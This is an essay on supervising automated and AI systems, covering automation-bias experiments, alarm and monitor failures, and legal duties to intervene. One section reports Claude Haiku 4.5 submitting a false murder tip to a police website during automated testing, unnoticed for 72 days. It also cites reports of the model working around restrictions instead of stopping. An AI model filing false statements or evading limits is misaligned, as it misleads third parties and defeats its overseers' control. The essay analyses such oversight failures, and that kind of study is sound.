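Researchers use the term complacency when people monitor an automated task too little because they are busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately, and explained both through attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. In a well-known 1993 experiment, volunteers in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to correct any faults the system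 missed, but they overlooked many of them unless engine monitoring was their only job. A plant operator who watches an AI controller while running two other units by hand is in much the same position.

But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that automation bias appears even in people with only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify. They cite a meta-analysis of healthcare studies in which wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

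### 199 correct actions between two errors

An AI system with an error rate of 0.5% gets one action in 200 wrong, so its supervisor sees an average of 199 correct actions between two errors. The gaps vary widely. If errors occur independently, the chance that a gap contains at least n correct actions is

0.995^n

which falls to 10% at n = 459. One gap in ten is therefore at least that long. A nurse who checks 40 dose changes per shift would see no error at all in 82% of shifts. At two minutes per check, the nurse would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes checking for every error there was to find, and would be right 99.5% of the time by approving everything unread.

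Supervisors learn only from the errors they notice. If a program makes one error in 200 actions and the nurse supervising it misses half of these errors, the program appears to make only one in 400. The nurse then has less reason to check its actions, which could lead to more missed errors.

People are also worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. In related automation research, people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

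A more accurate system can make patients safer even if the nurse misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while the share of errors the nurse misses rises from 20% to 60%. In 10,000 dose changes, missed overrides fall from 100 to 30. But the nurse now catches 20 of 50 errors, compared with 400 of 500 before, so a hospital that justified the system by the nurse's checks would be relying on a safeguard that misses most errors.

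### Clinicians reading knee scans

Bauer cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians as an example of people failing to stay as alert as the EU AI Act requires. The clinicians checked 200 MRI scans for torn knee ligaments, once with an AI tool and once without, two weeks apart. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of the tool's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its stated confidence was low.

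With the tool, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes, and in 132 of these (45.5%) the tool was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The 45.5% that Bauer quotes sounds worse than it is, because the clinicians had made about 1,020 mistakes without the tool.

The study's figures also show how often the tool misled clinicians who were right without it. In about 560 readings, the clinician's unaided diagnosis was right and the tool was wrong, and clinicians gave a wrong diagnosis with the tool in 24% of these. In about 860 readings, the unaided diagnosis was wrong and the tool was right, and clinicians gave the correct diagnosis with the tool in 97% of these. So the clinicians accepted good advice much more readily than bad advice, but they still missed about a quarter of the errors they could have caught.

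Some of that quarter may be ordinary inconsistency. When the tool and the clinician's unaided diagnosis were both wrong, the clinician still diagnosed the scan correctly in the assisted round almost 40% of the time. Clinicians evidently change their minds about hard scans anyway, but the study had no second unaided round to measure how often.

Reading times suggest that the tool replaced some checking. Clinicians without specialist training in sports medicine cut their average time per scan from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds, and the tool misled each of them about 4.5 times in 200 scans. Specialists hardly sped up (8.8 to 8.4 seconds), and the tool misled each of them about 1.6 times. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the tool had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out by asking its supervisors whether they have this problem.

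### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach's team tested 28 pathology experts on a task that, like choosing a dose, requires a numerical answer. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

The AI system improved the experts' performance overall, but it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6–11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI system.

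One way to measure this leaning is the weight of advice:

ω = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight ω measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI system's advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI system suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, ω is 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure.

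Averaging the system's recommendation with the supervisor's own judgment is sensible if both are about equally accurate and come from independent evidence, but it causes trouble when one is badly wrong. Suppose an insulin program proposes 30 units, the nurse thinks 20 is right, and the nurse compromises on 25. The hospital's log would record an override, but if the nurse was right, the patient still gets a quarter more insulin than needed. Counting overrides would miss the half of the program's error that the nurse left uncorrected.

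Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's output may offer little protection against automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI tool's mammogram ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and revised towards it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own first reading.

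### The effect of effort

Correcting an AI system's output usually takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of that extra work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

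Participants who had to type the correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but made fewer needless changes, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore raised the level of doubt at which people were willing to act, without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Raising an override threshold involves the same trade-off. Whether it is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a hospital where a missed override is nine times as bad as a needless one, it would be harmful even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

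Attitudes to AI and automation mattered too. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about them a week before the task, the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more needless changes. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect had no clear effect either.

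Participants in this experiment may have missed some errors because they didn't know the reporting rules, rather than because of automation bias. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes and mixed-up digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures unaided, so their results don't show how much each cause contributed. The two problems need different remedies, because becoming more suspicious will just lead a supervisor who doesn't know the rules to make more needless changes.

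### Experience and training

Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. A simulated AI tool gave the right category for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

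| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. They don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Still, it is hard to believe that very experienced radiologists would have rated fewer than half of ordinary mammograms correctly without help.

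Training in AI doesn't prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians, half of whom received some deliberately flawed recommendations from a chatbot. That half scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, while the half who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

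The most encouraging result comes from Kahn's team, which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. The team compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, whom researchers had tested in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

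In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The comparison between the cadets and the public doesn't prove that military training works, because the public sample dates from three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools, and the cadets were volunteers from one academy. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, but that knowledge didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

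Both groups changed their answers nearly as often on advice from a human analyst as on advice from an AI system. Cadets did so 6.1% of the time for the analyst and 6.5% for the AI, and members of the public did so 11.1% and 12.1% of the time. Part of automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject correct AI advice, and a supervisor who does this overrides the system needlessly. In the same experiment, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

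Those two percentages are probably too high. According to the paper, they cover only trials in which the AI system contradicted the cadet's first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, including those in which it agreed with the cadet. The analysis covers 516. If it includes the rounds with agreement, a cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

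The same problem would affect the rates for following wrong advice, but probably not the ranking. Cadets did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), so wrong advice should have contradicted them more often, and they still followed it less.

The experiment described earlier, in which many radiologists set aside confident AI predictions, provides stronger evidence of distrust. In the latest version of the study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, though extra information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, although both drew partly on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a human or the AI system, and rarely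 to a human with AI assistance.

The research doesn't support explaining the disagreement simply by saying that automation bias mainly affects amateurs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people working with AI systems. Even when the systems were alike in suggesting one option and leaving the decision to the user, the studies disagreed on whether experts in the field showed automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague task descriptions, artificial settings and too little testing with the system's intended users.

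One plausible explanation is that automation bias depends on how easily someone can check the system's output. An expert doing a familiar task can often decide from the raw data, as the knee specialists apparently did, and so has less need to rely on the system. The mammogram results suggest that this protection weakens when the case is ambiguous and the wrong suggestion is close to the right one.

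### From advice to autonomous action

Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that advise. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. Autonomous AI systems operate at level 6 or above, but the experiments on knee scans, tumour cells, emissions figures, mammograms and aircraft all tested people at level 4 or 5. Of the experiments described here, only the 1993 flight simulator study used automation that acted by itself, and it was far simpler than a modern AI agent.

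The experiments also contained many more errors than a hospital should tolerate.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Correct outputs per error |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | about 9% | 10 |
| Mammograms, after the first ten | 30% | 2.3 |
| Emissions figures | 40% or 70%, depending on the group | 1.5 or 0.4 |
| Aircraft | about 50% | 1 |
| Hypothetical system with a 0.5% error rate | 0.5% | 199 |

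Several differences suggest that missed overrides will be more common with autonomous systems than in these experiments. Participants had to look at every case, whereas a supervisor may not look at all. The experiment with cadets also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Autonomous systems will make errors less often, and supervisors will have to watch for longer. If a supervisor does nothing, the AI system's decision stands. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor may therefore feel safer leaving a doubtful dose alone than changing it, especially if juries, like the mock jurors described earlier, judge doctors harshly for rejecting standard advice.

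A presentation published by NASA makes a similar point about automation in general. The more a machine does, the greater the benefit when it works and the greater the problem when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation.

Other differences suggest the opposite. A nurse responsible for real patients has more reason to be careful than an online volunteer paid about £2, and may have information about the patient that the program lacks. The nurse also has hours rather than seven seconds to decide. Even for advice, the evidence covers only some kinds of work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given wrong AI suggestions to people performing live ultrasound scans.

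The effect probably has the same direction in autonomous systems, since the flight-simulator result is consistent with this, but the percentages do not transfer. A hospital could not reliably use the 7% from pathology or the 24% from the knee scans to predict its own missed overrides.

### The written threshold and the working one

Trust and effort both change the point at which a supervisor acts, even if the hospital's rule stays the same. Under the earlier override rule, a supervisor should step in when p, the chance that an override would correct an error, exceeds (F + c)/(F + M). Let e be the effort of overriding as the supervisor feels it, measured in the same units of harm. Let k be the chance of error the supervisor perceives, divided by the true chance. The supervisor then acts when

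kp > (F + c + e) / (F + M)

so the working threshold is

p > (F + c + e) / k(F + M)

Suppose a missed override does nine times as much harm as a needless one and c is zero. The written threshold is then 10%. If the effort feels half as bad as a needless override, and the supervisor thinks errors are half as likely as they are, the working threshold is 30%. A sceptic who thinks errors are twice as likely as they are, and doesn't mind the effort, has a working threshold of 5%. Two nurses on the same ward could therefore follow the same rule in good faith with working thresholds that differ by a factor of six.

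The annotation experiment is evidence for both effects, since typing a correction raises e and a favourable view of AI plausibly lowers k. What people hear about a system may also change k. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still being tested. This difference is reasonable if the description is true, but it also means a vendor's sales material can raise a hospital's working threshold.

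A hospital can lower its written threshold to offset misplaced trust, but a lower threshold doesn't help with actions that nobody examines because of inattention. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 dose changes were wrong, and the nurse caught 10 errors with a high threshold and 18 with a low one. If a heavy workload means that the nurse properly examines only 60% of the changes, those numbers fall to about 6 and 11, and no threshold can raise them above 12. Catching the other errors requires an alarm, a smaller workload or some other change to the job.

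A trigger that doesn't require the supervisor to estimate p depends less on how much the supervisor trusts the system. For example, a rule to phone the patient after repeated dose increases applies regardless of what the nurse thinks of the program. But the call still takes effort, and someone or something has to count the increases.

These findings complicate legal tests based on what competent practitioners do. If very experienced radiologists get most mammograms wrong when the AI suggestion is wrong, a supervisor who accepts the same suggestion may have done what most competent colleagues would do. A court applying such a test might then find no negligence, even though the patient was harmed. Under Htin's proposal, the patient would have a better argument against the hospital, which could have foreseen the bias.

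The EU AI Act's provision on staying alert to automation bias has a similar weakness. The clinicians in the knee study had received a warning and seen examples of the tool's errors, and those the researchers interviewed were sure it hadn't misled them. A record of how many known errors a supervisor caught would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate from a course on automation bias.

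## When monitoring fails before the human can act

Even a supervisor with no automation bias cannot correct an error that the screen never shows or shows too late. Training supervisors to be more sceptical does not help, because the monitoring fails before they have anything to judge.

### An alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that scans patients' electronic records and alerts staff to likely cases. Staff depend on the model much as the supervisor of an autonomous AI system depends on an alarm, though the model is not itself autonomous because it doesn't treat patients.

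*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, about 7%. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays.

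On these figures, a patient with an alert had about a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with about 5.4% for a patient without one and 6.6% for all patients on average. The absence of an alert was therefore almost no reason for reassurance, though a busy nurse could easily have found it reassuring.

Part of the problem was the definition of sepsis. Epic had defined it by the treatment patients received, whereas Wong and colleagues used criteria from US health agencies. A model trained to predict treatment can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture, but an alert based on those signs gives the doctor no new information.

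In 2024 another Michigan team tested for this using the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic's model reached 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47 when the team counted only those made before doctors had begun to respond.

Results elsewhere varied, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are probably the hospitals that most need a good alarm. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision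 Support Tools* found that Epic's prediction models, not just the one for sepsis, generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's own records instead of using the same fixed weights everywhere. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The first version's 67% miss rate therefore can't be used to judge the current model. But only a small share of the new version's many alerts were correct, and its performance still differed widely between hospitals. According to the same paper, hospitals commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, so many may not know how well theirs works.

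### Accuracy that drifts

A model that passed its tests can also get worse without any change to its code, because the patients, the equipment or the way staff keep records has changed. Engineers call this performance drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was producing false alerts. Across 24 American hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks around the first Covid cases.

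Staff noticed that drift because they got many more alerts. If the model had drifted the other way, they would have had fewer alerts and no obvious reason to complain.

Some common measures of accuracy don't detect drift either. In 2017 researchers examined models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals over nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but they increasingly overstated the risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem. If it acted whenever the stated risk passed 10%, it would have acted on patients whose true risk was lower.

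Averages can hide drift too. Suppose an insulin program makes serious errors in 0.5% of dose changes for six months, then a new glucose sensor raises the rate to 1.5%. A hospital that accepts up to 1% and checks only the year-to-date average would see 0.64% at the end of the seventh month, and would not see its limit exceeded at any point in the first year.

### More alerts than anyone can read

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses when they prescribe. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts and keep the order. A 2020 review found dismissal rates between 46% and 96%.

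Many alerts deserve dismissal, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, clinicians dismissed 73% of alerts, and reviewers judged 60% of those dismissals appropriate. By that judgment, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 29 of every 100 alerts. Receiving more alerts seems to make the problem worse. In a 2017 study of primary care, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

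In 2013 a doctor at a San Francisco hospital meant to order one antibiotic tablet for a 16-year-old but entered the dose per kilogram of body weight, so the order came to 38½ tablets. The software warned the doctor and a pharmacist of an overdose, and both dismissed the alert. A robot packed the tablets, a barcode scanner confirmed that they matched the order, and a nurse gave them to the patient, who had a seizure but survived. Robert Wachter, a physician at the hospital, wrote in *The Digital Doctor* (2015) that its pharmacists got alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month.

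Industrial operators have the same problem over much shorter periods. The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 4.8 seconds for each operator if split evenly. The control system also showed a crucial valve as open when it was shut, so reading every alarm might not have been enough.

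Each alarm in a flood may be correct and, considered alone, may leave enough time for a human response. But if an operator takes 11 minutes to deal with the first alarm, they cannot start on the second until those 11 minutes have passed. An alarm list that looks safe when each entry is checked separately can therefore be unworkable when a single fault triggers many alarms at once.

### The Uber crash, second by second

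The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 produced an alert only a fifth of a second before it hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and cabin video. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
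|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will continue along the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve; an attentive driver could now see her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
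| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

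Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

The NTSB calculated that full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun about 2 seconds before impact. That figure is cautious. It seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The car needed roughly 21 metres to stop from about 70 km/h, and it was still about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Instant, full braking might therefore have worked until about 1.1 seconds before impact, but the alert sounded 0.9 seconds after that.

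A useful alert would have had to come even earlier, since people take a second or more to react. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning might have come early enough. In Volvo's simulations, it sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had disabled both systems while its own software was driving, partly to prevent radar interference.

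The late alert doesn't excuse the operator, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the design worked only if someone constantly watched the road, and it had no way to regain a distracted operator's attention in time.

### The Sriwijaya Air crash, second by second

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. An autopilot was steering the aircraft, and an autothrottle was setting engine power by moving a lever for each engine. The right lever stuck at climb power, so the autothrottle pulled the left one further back to compensate. The right engine's greater thrust then pushed the aircraft to the left while the autopilot was steering right.

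The table draws on the analysis by Indonesia's accident investigators, which AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces at length.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | The left lever starts to move back; the right one stays put |
| 07:39:37 | A pilot makes a routine altitude callout |
| 07:39:40 | A safety monitor should disconnect the autothrottle but does not |
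| 07:39:48 | The wings are level, and the aircraft begins to roll left instead of right |
| 07:39:54 | It has rolled 7° left; a pilot makes another routine callout |
| 07:39:59 | It has rolled 24° left while a pilot confirms a new altitude with air traffic control |
| 07:40:03 | The bank-angle warning sounds at 37° |
| 07:40:05 | The captain disconnects the autopilot, then turns the control wheel left for four seconds |
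| 07:40:10 | The autothrottle disconnects, 30 seconds late |
| 07:40:19 | Someone moves the thrust levers by hand |

The flight recorder stopped about 20 seconds after the autothrottle disconnected, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

The investigators did not identify the last moment at which the pilots could have saved the aircraft, but they considered the 17 seconds between the two callouts long enough for the pilots to resume checking the flight path. The lever positions, engine readings and attitude display all showed that something was wrong, but no alarm sounded until 07:40:03.

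An override probably could have worked even at 37° if the crew had promptly rolled right, which puts the last good moment to act at about 07:40:05. FlightGlobal reports that in March 2020 the same aircraft, with the same captain on board, rolled 41° left because of a similar fault, and the crew recovered. The comparison is rough because the two flights differed in altitude and probably in thrust.

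The captain acted at about that moment, but in the wrong direction. The autopilot had been holding the control wheel to the right, which may have made the captain think the aircraft was banking too far right. Disconnecting the autopilot removed the system that was resisting the roll, while the faulty autothrottle stayed on for another five seconds. A supervisor of several linked AI agents could make the same mistake by stopping an agent that is behaving strangely because it is compensating for an error elsewhere.

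The monitor that should have disconnected the autothrottle had failed silently. The investigators suspected that it was receiving too low a reading from a spoiler, a panel on the wing, but couldn't establish why. In Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022), the avionics engineer Peter Lemme argues that the crew would not have lost control if the monitor had worked on time. The monitor had failed in the same way in March 2020, but nobody reported the fault on that flight, so nobody knew that this protection was missing.

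### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

People discover some errors long after the action is complete. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

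Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company stopped the automated testing that had produced the tip only when it discovered the tip. In those 72 days, an insulin program that sent one instruction a day would have sent 72 instructions to each patient.

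Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic's October 2026 report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions could easily have treated the false tip as permitted.

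Anthropic said that most of the incidents in its report were cases of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and that it was changing its training to make this less likely (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026)). The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that description well because nothing in the published accounts suggests that a restriction blocked Claude. Training a model to stop at restrictions would not necessarily prevent an error that no restriction covers.

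The harm was small because the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic described the impact of its incidents as minimal, while the police called the delay in detecting and reporting this one "unacceptable". Both can be right, because Anthropic's monitoring did nothing to limit the harm, and a more convincing tip might have reached a detective weeks before anyone at the company knew it existed.

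### Approval in bulk

A signal can also arrive on time but reach someone who cannot use it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying the process sped up payment and took place after patients had received care.

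Completing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. The software was a simple matching program, not modern AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that produces decisions faster than its reviewers can read them. A nurse with 90 minutes to approve 200 dose changes can spend 27 seconds on each, or two minutes on 45 of them and none on the other 155.

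Other reviewers have time but little authority. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm was a guide and did not decide coverage. But an employee held to that target could change a predicted 20-day stay by less than five hours.

Approval rates alone can't show whether reviewers are actually checking a system's decisions. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into categories of support from 2014, job-centre clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of its decisions. A rate that low could mean that the software was excellent or that the clerks never checked its decisions. To find out which, an organisation needs to know how long reviewers spend on each case and whether they catch errors that someone else has already identified.

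### What the supervisor should have known

Many duties to intervene depend on what the person knew. If nurses must act once they know a dose is dangerous, the duty never arises when the program shows nothing unusual. In the Michigan sepsis study, a duty to respond to every alert would have covered only 843 of the 2,552 cases.

A rule that requires an organisation to act only on problems it actually knows about also rewards it for not looking. Suppose two hospitals use the same program, and each has 50 serious errors in 10,000 dose changes a year. One reviews a 10% sample and finds about five of the errors. The other reviews nothing. Only the first hospital has to act, because only it knows of a problem, although the second is no safer.

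The "should have known" test from negligent supervision removes that advantage. Reviewing 1,000 dose changes at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a year, which is a small burden compared with 50 serious errors. The second hospital could therefore be at fault for not reviewing them.

The "should have known" test should hold a supervisor to what a competent person would have noticed from the same screen in the same time, and an organisation to what its records would have shown if someone had read them. Sriwijaya Air's maintenance log held 65 pilot reports about the autothrottle. Flight data also showed that the levers had moved apart seven times before, although no pilot had reported it. The maintenance engineers probably did not know that the autothrottle fault kept returning. They ran the computer's self-test, got a result of "no faults" and stopped looking.

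Uber's records strengthen the argument that it should have known its operators were inattentive. It rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing them, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. On the crash trip, she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

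The choice of test also changes when a duty starts. If the duty to report the false tip started when Anthropic learned of it, Anthropic took nine days to tell the police. If it started when Anthropic should have known, the delay was 74 days, assuming that a reasonable company would have reviewed its model's submissions to outside websites every week and found the tip by 25 July. Courts would have to decide what was reasonable without being swayed by how obvious the error looks afterwards.

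A "should have known" test can also backfire. If every alert on a screen counts as something the supervisor should have known, a hospital or software vendor can protect itself by sending more alerts, and the nurse then becomes responsible for missing one warning among hundreds.

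## Measures that make overrides more reliable

A hospital can give its nurses better information and more time to read it. It can also change what happens when nobody responds, and test whether its supervisors catch errors. Some of these measures cause new errors.

### Withholding doubtful output

A system can help keep people from following wrong output by withholding answers that are likely to be wrong and asking the human to decide alone, a method called selective prediction. Researchers have mostly evaluated this in simulations, which assume that people who get no answer decide as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

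Each clinician read nine written cases, based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, and decided how to treat them. The common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and the chronic lung disease COPD. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each cause has its own standard treatment.

The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, and three of those patients had at least one misleading score. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw a message in place of each misleading score, saying that the model deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message was not a sign of whether the patient had the condition.

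The table gives the results for the conditions on which the model was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among those who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated, among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores restored almost all of the accuracy lost in diagnosis but less than half of the accuracy lost in treatment. It eliminated nearly all the extra needless treatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which may harm patients with respiratory failure more than overtreatment does.

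When the model showed nothing about a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily. Undertreatment rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Experience with AI may not explain the difference, since the second group was also older and included more physicians.

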